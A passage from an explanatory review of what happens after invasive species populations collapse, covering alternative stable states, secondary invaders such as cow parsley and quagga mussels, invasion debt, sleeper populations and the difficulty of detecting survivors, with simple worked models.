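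That was only the best-fitting version of the model, however. The researchers used the model to generate 1,000 artificial sets of records and fitted it again to each. Excluding a few cases where one species could never invade the other, 58% of the fits had alternative stable states. In the other 42%, crayfish and sunfish could live together at intermediate rates, so each set of conditions had only one outcome. The original data were also compatible with either animal having no effect on the other. Whether alternative stable states exist therefore remains uncertain, despite three decades of records and an eight-year experiment on a whole lake.

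The simulations also produced hysteresis without alternative stable states. Hansen and colleagues made conditions steadily worse for crayfish over 200 simulated years, then reversed the change. The switch to sunfish and the switch back happened under different conditions, even in a version of the model with only one stable state. The populations lagged behind the changing conditions because fish and crayfish take years to respond. When the researchers spread the change over 10,000 simulated years, this difference disappeared from that version but remained in the version with two stable states.

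Recovery was slower than invasion in both versions. With two stable states, crayfish took an average of 25 years to replace sunfish, and sunfish took 32 years to replace crayfish. With one stable state, the averages were 32 and 40 years.

Hansen and colleagues argue that the number of stable states may not matter much for these lakes. Both versions predicted a single outcome under most conditions, so managers would gain more from knowing what drives the switch, such as the water level. Low water could be a good time to trap crayfish. This is more hopeful than the worked example with high background pressure, in which the ecosystem stayed degraded even after the invader disappeared completely.

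### The comb jelly in the Black Sea

The Black Sea is a less clear-cut case. *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, a comb jelly from the Atlantic coast of the Americas, arrived there in the early 1980s, probably in ships' ballast water. Comb jellies are transparent animals that resemble jellyfish. *Mnemiopsis* eats fish eggs and larvae, as well as the zooplankton that anchovies eat. Its population exploded in the late 1980s, and anchovy catches collapsed at about the same time.

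A feedback like the one in the Wisconsin lakes is possible here. Fewer anchovies would leave more zooplankton for the comb jellies, and more comb jellies would eat more anchovy eggs and larvae. But when *Mnemiopsis* arrived, fishing had already depleted the large predatory fish and was removing great numbers of anchovies, while rivers carried in nutrients from farms and cities. The anchovy fishery might have collapsed even without the comb jellies, or they might have done much less harm in a healthier sea.

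The recovery is just as hard to interpret. In 1997 another comb jelly, *Beroe ovata*, appeared in the Black Sea. It feeds mainly on other comb jellies, and *Mnemiopsis* numbers fell sharply after it arrived. Zooplankton and some fish increased again, which shows that at least part of the damage was reversible. However, fishing had also changed, and less nutrient pollution had been reaching the sea since the early 1990s, when farming and industry declined in the former communist countries around it.

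In the terms of the worked example, the invader's contribution and the background pressure in the Black Sea both rose and then fell. An ecosystem with two stable states could switch from one to the other and back under those conditions, but an ecosystem with one stable state would also get worse and then better. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether recovery began at a lower total pressure than the collapse did. They have only one Black Sea collapse to study, no uninvaded sea to compare it with, and no common scale for adding up the pressures from fishing, nutrients and comb jellies.

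### Stuck ecosystems and slow ones

On the San Francisco mudflats, as on the New Zealand islands cleared of mammals, a slow recovery can be hard to tell from a failed one. Reynolds and colleagues warn that researchers who check the mudflats too rarely, or stop too soon, could mistake a slow recovery for an alternative stable state.

In the equation, an ecosystem that is recovering slowly can look much like one that will never recover. Suppose that one unit of time in the model is five years, and that total pressure drops suddenly from 0.70 to a new level. At a pressure of 0.30, degradation falls from 1.68 to 0.5 in about 31 years. At 0.38, just below the threshold for recovery, the same improvement takes about 109 years. At 0.40, just above the threshold, degradation never falls that far. After 50 years, degradation would be 1.21 at a pressure of 0.38 and 1.28 at 0.40. Normal variation between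 years could easily hide this difference.

A sudden shift in the records is not proof of two states either. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, point to abrupt changes in the northern Pacific that researchers had often cited as examples. Longer records showed that they were part of a regular cycle lasting many years. Finding a positive feedback is not enough, since other processes may cancel it out. Schröder and colleagues accept four kinds of experiment as direct tests:

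- Raise an outside pressure until the ecosystem switches, then lower it again. With two stable states, the ecosystem switches back at a different level.
- Disturb the ecosystem severely for a short time and then leave it alone. With two stable states, it may never return.
- Start several copies of an ecosystem in different conditions and then treat them identically. With two stable states, they can end up different.
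- Start several copies alike and treat them identically. With two stable states, chance alone can send them to different outcomes.

The first test is reliable only if the pressure changes slowly enough for the animals and plants to respond, as the crayfish simulations showed. Otherwise, even an ecosystem with one stable state will appear to switch back late.

Schröder and colleagues also require the contrasting states in each test to last for at least one complete turnover, meaning that every individual present at the start has died and been replaced. Otherwise, a supposedly stable state may consist only of long-lived survivors. Mudsnails on the San Francisco mudflats might live for 70 years, so a conclusive test there could take about that long.

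Schröder and colleagues found 35 experiments of these kinds. Fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Of the other 21, 13 showed alternative stable states and 8 showed none. Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments showed alternative states, compared with only 3 of the 9 in the field. Steady laboratory conditions may make two states easier to detect, while changing weather and frequent disturbances may keep a wild ecosystem from settling into either one. Field experiments more closely resemble conditions after an invasion, but nine are too few to show how often invaded ecosystems stay altered.

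Ecosystem engineers, organisms that change their physical surroundings, also make alternative states harder to identify, because two states count as alternatives only if the outside conditions are the same. Cleared mud that is higher and siltier than the mud next to it is a different environment. If native animals fail to return to it, the cause may be the raised ground and not a feedback among the living species. Schröder and colleagues therefore ask for additional experiments in these cases to separate causes from consequences.

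After an invader collapses, managers could test why habitat remains degraded by restoring some patches, leaving similar ones alone, and then stopping all intervention. If the untreated patches eventually catch up, the ecosystem was recovering slowly and restoration only sped it up. If the restored patches stay healthy for a full turnover while the others stay degraded, both states are stable under present conditions, and restoring more patches should have lasting benefits. If the restored patches degrade again, the remaining pressure is probably too high, and managers would need to reduce it before trying again.

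## Secondary invaders that fill the gap

When a dominant invader declines, it frees space, light, food or nutrients, and another non-native species, called a secondary invader, may take them before native species can. The secondary invader may have lived at the site for years while the dominant species kept it scarce.

A newcomer can also cause an earlier invader's decline, as quagga mussels do when they displace zebra mussels. Strayer and colleagues suggest that this may happen often where new species keep arriving. If species that spread quickly tend to be weak competitors, the early arrivals will boom and then lose out to species that spread more slowly but compete better. Ecologists have reported such replacements among plants, insects, crustaceans and rats.

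Ecologists disagree about how broadly to define "secondary invasion". O'Loughlin and Green proposed a narrow definition. *Secondary invasion re-redefined* (Pearson, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) calls this "invader-contingent" invasion and treats it as a special case of a broader phenomenon. The broader definition better suits the aftermath of a population collapse, because a weed can fill a gap without help from the species that used to occupy it.

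### Four causes

A non-native species may be the one to fill the gap for several reasons, which often act together:

- Release from competition: the dominant invader was using most of the light, water or space, and its decline makes them available.
- Conditions that the first invader created: extra nitrogen from a nitrogen-fixing plant, for example, favours fast-growing weeds.
- Side effects of control: herbicide can kill native plants along with the target, and digging or felling exposes bare soil.
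- A shortage of native seed or colonists: natives could live at the site but do not reach it in time.

All of these except the side effects of control can apply after a natural bust. A drought or disease that kills a whole stand, for example, can leave bare ground without digging or felling.

Biological control resembles a natural collapse more closely than felling or spraying does, because managers release an enemy of the invader and leave the ground alone. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Reveal Dynamics and Potential Mechanisms of Secondary Invasion* (2023) describes research on 14 other invasive plants after a leaf beetle had controlled common ragweed. According to the Academy, secondary invasion is a serious obstacle to recovery, and little is known about how it works.

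A simple model of a contest for empty ground shows how the causes combine. Suppose that seeds of one weed and one native land at random, and that each plant keeps the spot where it establishes. The weed's expected share of the ground is:

w = sa / (sa + nb)

- s is the number of weed seeds that reach each square metre, and a is the chance that one of them grows into an adult.
- n is the number of native seeds that reach each square metre, and b is the chance that one of them grows into an adult.

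In this hypothetical example, 20 weed seeds reach each square metre. Each has a 5% chance of establishing in nitrogen-rich soil and a 2% chance in normal soil. A native seed has a 4% chance in either soil. Where native seed is scarce, 5 seeds reach each square metre, and where it is plentiful, 25 do.

| Soil | Native seed | Weeds established per m² | Natives established per m² | Weed's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
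| Nitrogen-rich | scarce | 1.0 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Normal | scarce | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Nitrogen-rich | plentiful | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Normal | plentiful | 0.4 | 1.0 | 29% |

With these numbers, the shortage of native seed helps the weed more than the enriched soil does, though other numbers could reverse that. The model doesn't include how quickly plants germinate or mature. If the weed does either sooner than the native plants, its share will be larger than calculated.

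When an invasive population collapses, release from competition determines how much ground becomes available, while seed supply and growing conditions determine which species take it. Release can therefore explain why secondary invaders increase after the collapse, but it cannot by itself explain why they increase more than native species.

### The pooled evidence from weed control

*Secondary invasion* (Pearson, Ortega and colleagues, 2016) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 168 studies of efforts to control non-native plants on land. Only 29% of the studies had measured the rest of the plant community well enough to reveal a secondary invasion. The researchers pooled 60 cases from 38 studies.

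Control suppressed the target in 96% of studies, according to a later summary of the results by Pearson and Ortega (2016) in *The Ecology and Management of Plant Invasions*, and the target declined strongly overall in the pooled analysis. Native plants increased only weakly. Other non-native plants increased with a mean effect size twice that of the natives. Effect size is a standardized measure of change, so this does not mean that the newcomers covered twice as much new ground. Authorities or researchers already classed 89% of the newcomers identified as noxious or invasive.

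Pearson and colleagues found that secondary invaders increased more where the target had declined more. Neither the method of control nor the target's growth form, such as grass or shrub, explained the differences between cases. The researchers concluded that secondary invaders probably increase mainly because the target is suppressed, but that side effects of control, legacies of the target, differences between native and introduced species, and changing environmental conditions may also contribute.

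If side effects were the main cause, harsher methods should produce larger secondary invasions. The analysis found no such pattern, but 60 cases spread over several methods may be too few to reveal one. A more thorough treatment may also both kill more of the target and disturb more ground, which would produce the same correlation.

All of these cases followed deliberate control. If release from competition is the main cause of secondary invasion, such invasions should also be common after natural collapses, but the analysis does not test that. It also leaves the weak native response largely unexplained. A plausible reason is that few natives remain to compete for the vacant ground, especially after the long invasions that Thakur and colleagues found most harmful to native diversity.

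### Lodgepole pine in Patagonia and New Zealand

Lodgepole pine, a North American conifer, has invaded southern Chile and New Zealand. Research there helps separate the causes of secondary invasion, because one experiment kept disturbance low and others isolated the effects of the soil.

In Chile, Fuentes‐Lillo's team marked out plots at two sites, a mountain forest of monkey puzzle trees and the naturally treeless Patagonian steppe. Each site had 12 pairs of 100-square-metre plots, which ranged from light to heavy pine invasion. In December 2015 the team sawed down every pine in one plot of each pair and removed the wood, taking care not to damage the soil or the native plants. They recorded the vegetation over the next two summers.

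In the steppe, the soil became moister and warmer, close to the conditions in plots that had held almost no pine. Temperature and light in the forest plots also partly returned to their former levels. But neither the number nor the abundance of native species increased significantly at either site. Non-native plants became more abundant in the steppe, though the number of non-native species did not rise significantly. Two weeds of open ground, sheep's sorrel and field mouse-ear, increased at both sites.

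In the steppe, the weeds increased mainly in plots where the pines had been sparse, and not where they had been dense. This pattern fits better with weeds that were already growing among scattered pines and spread when the trees went than with weeds helped by changes the pines left behind. Those changes would be expected to help most where the pines had been dense. Livestock had also disturbed the steppe heavily, which may have given the weeds an early foothold. Two summers may be too short for slow-growing natives to respond. The team suspects that the seed bank held little native seed but did not measure it.

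In New Zealand, *Belowground legacies of Pinus contorta invasion and removal result in multiple mechanisms* combined field observations with a test of several plant species grown in the soil. The paper describes the outcome as "invasional meltdown", in which one invader makes it easier for others to establish. Both the pines and their removal transformed life below ground. According to Fuentes‐Lillo's summary, nutrients cycled faster after the invasion, which hindered the restoration of tussock grassland and shrubland.

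*Soil and litter legacy effects of pine invasion on subsequent reinvasion* (2025) describes a later experiment that tested which conifer would benefit. Researchers collected soil and fallen needles from uninvaded grassland and from lodgepole stands that managers had killed with herbicide two years earlier. They sterilized some of this material to kill its microbes and left the rest unsterilized. They then added small amounts to pots of sterile soil and grew seedlings of three conifers.

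| Conifer | Effect of the lodgepole pine legacy |
|---|---|
| Lodgepole pine | harmful |
| Douglas fir | neutral |
| Radiata pine | beneficial |

Soil microbes caused most of these differences. The legacy therefore hindered the pine that had created it and helped another non-native pine, which foresters plant widely in New Zealand. The needles helped seedlings to establish by forming a physical layer, but the microbes living on them hindered establishment.

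The experiment shows that conditions left by a first invader can favour a second even without felling or digging. But it covers only establishment and early growth in pots, and a hillside would also have grasses, grazing animals and drought. Radiata pine can benefit only where its seed arrives, so land near plantations is probably at the greatest risk.

Grasses may respond to the legacy too. *Legacy of pine invasion disrupts plant–soil feedback of native and non-native grasses* describes an experiment with two native and two non-native species. The researchers first grew each grass in live soil so that its own community of microbes could develop, then grew the grasses in one another's soil. In soil from uninvaded ground, each grass tended to grow worse where the same species had grown before. This helps species coexist because it puts whichever grass becomes common at a disadvantage. In soil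 from pine stands, the disadvantage disappeared or became an advantage, and the paper reports that this persisted after the pines had gone. The researchers expect the change to benefit the non-native grasses at the expense of the natives.

### Nootka lupin and cow parsley in Iceland

Iceland has a rare long record of an invader, the Nootka lupin, that sometimes declines without human help. People brought this blue-flowered plant from Alaska to restore eroded land. It fixes nitrogen and can turn bare gravel green within a few decades. Cow parsley, a tall white-flowered herb, arrived as a garden plant. The Icelandic Institute of Natural History's *Invasive plant species* lists both as invasive.

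An initial survey covered 93 plots at 15 sites. *Vegetation succession in areas colonized by the introduced Nootka lupin* (2001), published by RALA, Iceland's former agricultural research institute, reports that southern plots held 20 to 60 plant species outside the lupin patches and 5 to 25 in the oldest parts of them. About 20 years after the original measurements, surveyors returned and relocated 69 of the plots. *Langtímaáhrif alaskalúpínu á gróður og jarðveg á Íslandi* ("Long-term effects of Nootka lupin on vegetation and soil in Iceland"; Magnússon, Magnússon and Sigurðsson, 2018) reports the results.

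At most sites, lupin cover peaked 10 to 15 years after the plant arrived and then thinned to varying degrees. At a few southern sites it had largely or entirely disappeared within 25 to 45 years. Magnússon and colleagues propose that moss and grass grew so thickly under the lupins that new seedlings could not establish, and the old plants then died one by one. Less moss and grass grows in the drier north, so seedlings can keep replacing the old plants there.

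On the northern island of Hrísey, cow parsley took over. The researchers compared five plots there in 2011, running from old heath through lupin to cow parsley:

| Vegetation | Vascular plant species in the plot |
|---|---|
| Heath with heather and crowberry | 24 |
| Younger lupin | fewer than half as many |
| Older lupin | fewer again, with cow parsley spreading |
| Younger cow parsley | fewer than 10 |
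| Older cow parsley | 3 |

Cow parsley covered the last plot, with only traces of lupin and horsetail left. A survey that tracked only the lupin would have recorded its collapse as a success, although the native heath was worse off than before.

The researchers infer from the spatial sequence of the five plots that each patch of ground passes through the same stages over time. That is reasonable, since cow parsley was visibly spreading through the lupin, but the plots might have differed from the start. Cow parsley also smothered lupin that was still dense, so on Hrísey it displaced the lupin rather than filling a gap that had opened by itself. At the other northern sites that the team could remeasure, lupin was still present after up to 45 years.

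The usual explanation for the takeover is nitrogen, because cow parsley grows best in fertile ground. Under lupin, nitrogen in the top 10 centimetres of formerly barren southern soil increased by about 60 kilograms per hectare each year. But the northern heaths already had fairly rich soil, and the survey found no significant rise in total nitrogen there. Lupin may still have made more of the nitrogen available to plants without raising the total. It also killed the heather, which may have helped cow parsley as much as any increase in available nitrogen did.

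### Zebra and quagga mussels

Among mussels, the successor often does more damage than the species it replaces. In records from seven shallow lakes in New York State, Belarus, Hungary and the Netherlands, zebra mussels, which filter drifting algae out of the water, had their strongest effects within 5 to 10 years of arriving. In three Belarusian lakes without quagga mussels, the total mass of algae then returned about 50% of the way to its earlier level, and that of zooplankton about 30%. Water clarity, which the mussels had increased, returned only about 15% of the way.

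Quagga mussels later invaded the other four lakes. They reduced zebra mussels to low densities within about five years in Oneida Lake, New York, and Lake Balaton, Hungary. In all four lakes the total mass of mussels grew and chlorophyll, a measure of algae, fell further. In Oneida Lake the algae did not recover as they had in Belarus, and the zooplankton declined. In the much larger Great Lakes of North America, the quagga invasion increased the total mass of invasive mussels tenfold.

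Quagga mussels can live on soft mud and in cold, deep water as well as on the shallow rocks that suit zebra mussels. They also feed actively in the cold. In Oneida Lake, the water was clearer in early spring and late autumn during the quagga years than during the zebra years, but not in the warmer months. In Lakes Michigan and Huron, the spring bloom of algae disappeared only after quagga mussels arrived. A small bottom-living crustacean declined at the same time, and the lake whitefish that feed on it declined later.

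Competition theory gives a reason to expect this. Suppose an animal's population grows at a rate of cF − m, where F is the amount of food in the water, c is the growth each unit of food supports, and m is the death rate. The population stops growing when F falls to m/c, which ecologists call R*. When several species share one food, the species with the lowest R* outcompetes the others because it can persist at a food level too low for them.

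In a hypothetical example, the first invader has an R* of 4, the second has an R* of 2, and a native animal that eats the same algae has an R* of 5. The first invader lowers the food to 4, which is less than the native needs. If a disease then wipes out that invader and nothing replaces it, food rises above 5 and the native can return. If the second invader displaces the first instead, food drops to 2 and the native is even further from recovery.

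In this model, a successor that displaces the first invader by outcompeting it for food always leaves less food than the first invader did. A successor that arrives only after the first invader has collapsed for another reason might be a weaker competitor and do less harm. The cause of the collapse therefore gives some indication of how much harm the successor will do, at least where one shared resource limits all the species.

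The contrast between the lakes has weaknesses. The lakes that quagga mussels had not invaded were all in Belarus and the others were elsewhere, so regional differences may explain part of the contrast. Only Oneida Lake provides direct evidence that quagga mussels kept the total mass of algae from recovering. In the two Dutch lakes, nutrient pollution had fallen before the mussels returned, which would also reduce algae.

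### When native species win

In Lukomskoe, one of the Belarusian lakes, zebra mussels had fallen to a tenth of their former mass by 2005, about 30 years after their peak. A fish hatchery probably caused the collapse by adding nutrients to the water and depleting its oxygen. No quagga mussels moved in, and the lake returned almost completely to its condition before the invasion. The hatchery's nutrients may have contributed to this recovery by feeding the algae.

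Native plants also did well in parts of Iceland, especially where lupin had not formed a closed canopy. On dry northern gravel, lupin grew thinly, and native shrubs, grasses and herbs established between the lupin plants. By 2011, some plots there held more than 30 species. Drought probably also limited cow parsley, though nobody tested this.

At Vaðlareitur, also in the north, many young birches were already growing among the lupins in 1990, the tallest under 1.5 metres. By 2011 they had become a woodland up to six metres tall, with only sparse lupin beneath it. Because the birches were already established, they did not have to compete for vacant ground.

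A plant community dominated by a native species is not necessarily diverse. In a damp hollow at Hálsmelar, a native grass covered just over half of one plot as the lupin declined, but the plot held only four vascular plant species. The southern grasslands that replaced lupin had little in common with the open gravel and sand that the lupin had colonized.

These cases suggest that natives have the best chance if they are already growing at the site when the invader declines, the ground does not strongly favour weeds, and no aggressive non-native is nearby. The early increase of weeds in the Patagonian steppe may not last. Fuentes‐Lillo cites a comparable pine removal in which natives eventually gained the advantage.

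Replanting gives natives a head start. In the model of empty ground, raising the number of native seeds from 5 to 50 per square metre cuts the weed's share in nitrogen-rich soil from 83% to 33%. Also halving the number of weed seeds cuts it to 20%. Pearson and colleagues likewise recommend that managers suppress likely secondary invaders while quickly restoring natives to the vacated ground. They say this will require better replanting methods than those now available, and their analysis did not measure how well replanting works.

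Whether sowing is enough depends on what is keeping native species from recovering. In the Scottish oak woods where rhododendron had depleted the native seed bank, sowing replaces the missing seeds. Where pines have been felled, Fuentes‐Lillo suggests first clearing the needles, by hand or with a light fire, because they can keep native seeds from reaching the soil. On Hrísey, managers would need to remove the dense cow parsley before sowing because it would shade the seedlings. In a lake full of quagga mussels, restocking native plankton would achieve little while the mussels were still eating most of the algae.

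## Invasion debt and surviving remnants

The weeds that replace a collapsed invader are often already growing at the site. Many more non-native species live elsewhere in the region, in gardens, plantations and small wild populations, and some of them will become invasive decades from now whatever happens to today's worst invader. Ecologists use the term invasion debt for the future establishment, spread and damage by non-native species that people have already introduced. Extinction debt, by contrast, refers to native species that have yet to disappear.

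A collapsed invasive population may also recover. The few survivors form a remnant population, which can be too small to notice but still large enough to grow again.

### The parts of an invasion debt

Rouget, Robertson and colleagues (2016), in *Invasion debt*, divide the debt into four parts:

- introduction debt: the further species that people will bring into the region
- establishment debt: the species already introduced that will become invasive
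- spread debt: the extra area that invasive species will occupy
- impact debt: the extra harm they will do, which researchers often express as a cost

Introduction debt stretches the usual meaning, because these species have not arrived yet, and Rouget and colleagues calculate it separately. If each absent species has the same chance p of arriving in any one year, the number expected within T years is:

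arrivals = number of absent species × [1 − (1 − p)^T]

With 1,000 candidate species and a yearly chance of 0.1% each, about 20 would arrive in 20 years.

The entry *invasion debts* in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines the debt as the increase expected "in the absence of any interventions". People can therefore reduce it, for example by removing a species while it still grows in only one place.

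### Australian acacias in South Africa

Rouget and colleagues tried the idea on Australian acacias, the group that includes the *Acacia saligna* of the fynbos studies. South Africa has 66 introduced species, and there were enough records to model the climate needs of 58. The researchers counted a species as able to establish if at least ten cells of their map, each a quarter of a degree across, had a suitable climate. They then gave it a probability of becoming invasive by multiplying three scores:

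- 1 if the species is invasive elsewhere in the world, otherwise 0.5
- 1 if people plant it on a large scale, as in forestry or erosion control, otherwise 0.5
- 1 if it arrived before 1877, the average date for the acacias that are already invasive, otherwise 0.5

A widely planted species that is invasive elsewhere but arrived in 1900 would score 1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The establishment debt is the sum of these probabilities. To estimate spread, the researchers assumed that every species expands by 10% a year within its suitable climate. They measured impact as the cost of clearing the trees, US$9,535 per square kilometre.

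| | Present position | Debt over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced species | 66 | not estimated |
| Invasive species | 14 | 4 more |
| Area invaded | 244,835 km² | 62,260 km² more |
| Clearing cost | US$83.1 million (spent 1998–2008) | US$593.6 million |

The figure of four extra species is the least reliable of these. The researchers chose the scores of 1 and 0.5 for simplicity rather than estimating them from past invasions, and multiplying them does not give a date, so the 20-year limit is only approximate. The two areas are also hard to compare, because the forecast assumes that acacias cover only 1% of each map cell they occupy, whereas the present figure seems to count whole cells. If an area of 244,835 square kilometres grew by 10% a year, the trees would cover more than the entire country within 20 years.

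The case for acting early is stronger because it depends mostly on compound growth. *Acacia implexa* grows on about 600 hectares in the Western Cape. At the paper's rates, clearing it now would cost about US$57,000. If it spread by 10% a year for 20 years, it would cover about 4,000 hectares and cost about US$385,000 to clear. *Acacia saligna* has a smaller spread debt than many rarer species because it already fills much of its potential range, and it is too widespread to eradicate. Rouget and colleagues would give priority to species such as *Acacia paradoxa*, which is invasive in only one place but could live across much of the country.

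### Old trade and present invaders

A much wider comparison supports the idea that invasions lag decades behind their causes. In *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*, Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011) examined ten groups of organisms, from mosses and fungi to mammals, in 28 European countries. They compared the number of alien species now established in the wild in each country with its population density, economic output per person and share of output exported, and checked whether the figures for 1900 or 2000 matched better.

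The 1900 figures matched better, even though most of the introductions happened after 1950. Essl and colleagues conclude that the effects of today's much heavier trade will not fully show for several decades.

A correlation of this kind cannot measure the delay. Countries that were rich and well connected in 1900 may have kept importing plants and animals throughout the century, so their current totals of established aliens would include species that arrived long after 1900. These countries may also have had more naturalists to record new arrivals. Either explanation would produce the correlation even if every species had established soon after it arrived.

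The differences between groups are better evidence of a real lag. Birds and insects, which disperse well, matched recent conditions more closely than the other groups did, as expected if slow spread causes the delay. *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* later found, again, that older data on trade and governance explained recent numbers of alien species better than new data did. But its older data went back only to 1996, so it supports a delay of years or a couple of decades and provides little evidence about a delay of a century.

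### A recent estimate from New Zealand

*Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times than other naturalized* (2025) uses more than 130 years of New Zealand nursery catalogues to date the arrival of 1,395 ornamental plant species. By 2020, 340 of them (24%) had naturalized, meaning they sustained themselves in the wild. These species took an average of 60 years to naturalize after first appearing in a catalogue.

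New Zealand has restricted imports of ornamental plants for only about 30 years. A plant that went on sale in 1985 and took the average 60 years to escape would do so in 2045, so the paper infers a substantial invasion debt. It does not say how many of the other 1,055 species will escape, and many probably never will.

The 60-year average is probably too short for species that have yet to escape, because it includes only plants that already have, and the slowest are still in gardens. More encouragingly, the plants that invaded natural areas had shorter lags than other naturalized species. If that pattern holds, the worst of the older introductions may already be evident.

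Nobody has produced a comparable count for the whole world. For plants, *The global geography of plant invasion risk under future climate and land-use* comes closest by mapping where 9,701 naturalized species could live. It finds that 33.9% of the world's land already suits at least a tenth of them, and projects that this share will rise to about 37% by the end of the century. Many of the species may never reach the land that suits them.

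### Why one collapse leaves the debt in place

The acacia with the largest share of South Africa's 20-year, US$594 million clearing bill accounts for US$174 million of it. If that species disappeared, about 70% of the bill would remain.

Some of the other species will still be in a lag phase, present but not yet spreading. Robeck, Essl and colleagues looked for lags in more than 5,700 records of how plants spread, covering 3,505 naturalized species in nine regions. According to Earth.com's *Time bombs*, about a third of the plants had a significant lag, averaging 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in the United Kingdom. Robeck and colleagues warn that a species' present state is a poor guide to its later distribution.

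A lag can end when the climate changes, when a pollinator or other partner arrives, or when something disturbs the site. UC Davis reports that in 90% of cases the climate during the spreading phase differed from the climate during the lag. This is consistent with a climatic trigger but does not prove one, since the climate of almost any region differs somewhat between two periods decades apart.

The loss of a dominant species can also end the lag before an introduced species spreads. On one island, according to the Universities of Wisconsin, introduced fennel took over when people removed the cattle that had suppressed it for nearly a century.

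New species also keep arriving after a population collapses, because the routes that bring them, such as ports and plant nurseries, stay open. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species using combined dynamical and cost–density* cites an estimate that 200 species a year reach places outside their native range, mainly through trade and transport. *Biological invasions*, a global assessment, reports that around 20 alien plant species are newly recorded each year in Europe alone. The same routes can also reintroduce the species that collapsed.

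### Sleeper populations

A sleeper population is a non-native population that persists at low numbers, or in one small part of an ecosystem, and could erupt if conditions change. In *Sleeper populations as insidious forms of invasion debt*, Everts (2026) treats these populations as part of a wider invasion debt.

The best-known case is the spiny water flea in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. This predatory crustacean is about a centimetre long and comes from Europe and Asia. Biologists first noticed it in 2009, when it was suddenly abundant, but remains in the lake-bed mud showed that it had lived there for at least a decade, even though Mendota is one of the most closely studied lakes in the world.

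One abnormally cold summer seems to have triggered the flea's boom, when the water stayed close to the temperatures it prefers in its native range. According to the UW–Madison Center for Limnology's *Study*, billions of fleas thrived that summer and left billions of resting eggs on the lake bed, ready to hatch the next year. The flea ate much of the lake's *Daphnia*, the native water fleas that graze on algae, and the water lost nearly a metre of clarity.

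Spiny water fleas have remained prominent in the lake ever since. The cold may therefore have been needed to start the boom but not to sustain it, perhaps because the egg bank now lets the population survive poor years. The evidence that cold triggered the boom is the timing and the flea's preference for cool water, but other causes are hard to exclude with only one lake and one eruption.

Lake Mendota's water fleas had never boomed there before. A remnant left by a bust can also stay scarce and then boom, and Flood and colleagues call both kinds of population "sleepers". The African jewelfish was a sleeper in the Everglades for its first twelve years, so its scarcity since 2018 does not guarantee that it will stay scarce.

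If conditions become favourable again, the time a remnant needs to regain its old peak is roughly:

t = ln(1/f) / ln λ

Here f is the fraction of the peak population that survived, and λ is again the annual growth rate. A population that crashed by 99% and then doubles every year returns to its peak in 6.6 years. After a 99.9% crash it takes 10 years, so killing nine-tenths of the survivors delays the return by only 3.3 years. At the jewelfish's fastest recorded rate, 25-fold in a year, a remnant of 1% would need less than 18 months. The formula applies only once the cause of the bust has eased, because the remnant does not grow while a new predator or disease holds λ at or below 1.

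### How survivors may differ from the original invaders

A collapse can change an invader's traits as well as its numbers if some individuals are better able to survive it and their offspring inherit that ability. Suppose that 100 animals in a population of 10,000 carry a gene that helps protect them from a disease. The disease kills half of these and 99% of the rest, leaving 50 resistant animals and 99 susceptible ones. The resistant share has risen from 1% to 34%. If a second outbreak killed each group at the same rate as before, it would kill about 83% of the population, compared with 99% in the first.

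European rabbits in Australia are the classic example of an invasive population recovering after a collapse. The authorities released the myxoma virus in 1950, and it killed most of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, biologists who exposed wild rabbits to a standard strain of the virus found that fewer died than before. The virus also became milder, so evolution in the rabbits explains only part of their recovery.

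This was a deliberate release, and there is little direct evidence from natural busts. Flood and colleagues mention shifts in an invader's traits as one reason its effects may not rise and fall with its numbers, but they did not test whether the surviving jewelfish differ from those of the boom. A bust also may not select for particular traits. If a drought kills every fish except those in one deep pool, the survivors may just have been lucky. A very small remnant can also lose useful gene variants by chance, which may leave it weaker than the population that invaded.

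Survivors of poisoning may resist the poison, and survivors of intensive trapping may be warier of traps, so repeating the same treatment could work less well. To test for this, researchers could raise the offspring of survivors and of a population that never crashed in the same conditions, expose both groups to the same threat and compare death rates. The shared conditions are needed because survivors in the wild may do better merely from having more food per head.

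### When nobody can find the invader

A survey is most likely to miss an invader just after a bust, when managers most want to know whether it has gone. If a survey has a chance q of finding any one individual, and there are N individuals, the chance that it finds at least one is:

d = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If a survey has a 0.1% chance of detecting each animal (q), it has a 99% chance of finding the species when there are 5,000 animals. After a 99% crash leaves 50 animals, the same survey has only a 5% chance of finding the species. It would take 60 surveys to bring the chance of missing the species every time below 5%. Real surveys can do worse, because these figures assume that each animal is detected independently, while survivors often cluster in places that are hard to search.

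In *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*, Sun, Everts and colleagues list remote habitats, private land and infrequent monitoring among the reasons established species go unrecorded. Museum specimens moved the first Chilean record of the sea squirt *Asterocarpa humilis* 103 years earlier.

Testing water for DNA that animals shed can improve the odds of detection. This method revealed Asian carp in waterways around Chicago where fishing surveys had missed them, and an early population of New Zealand mud snails in Pennsylvania rivers. A positive result doesn't prove that a live animal is at the site, because DNA can drift downstream or come from a dead animal. The test can also miss a population that sheds too little DNA, or dormant eggs buried in the mud.

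Dormant stages also affect how long a search must last. In Lake Mendota, finding no swimming fleas for one summer would be weak evidence that no eggs remained on the lake bed. Surveys would have to find no fleas over several summers in which eggs could hatch, including at least one cold summer, to provide good evidence that the species had gone.

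## How often and how fast ecosystems recover

Native species do not always return after an invader becomes scarce, and nobody yet knows how often they do. The evidence comes from a few natural collapses and many more removals.

A simple way to measure recovery is to ask how far an ecosystem has moved back from its invaded level towards its uninvaded one:

recovery = (present level − invaded level) / (uninvaded level − invaded level)

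Suppose a meadow had 20 native plant species before an invasion, 10 at the invasion's height and 16 some years after the collapse. The count fell by 10 and then rose by 6, so recovery is 60%. A negative result means the meadow has lost more species since the collapse. Most surveyors have no counts from before the invader arrived, so they usually use a similar uninvaded site nearby as the baseline.

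### Rusty crayfish in Wisconsin

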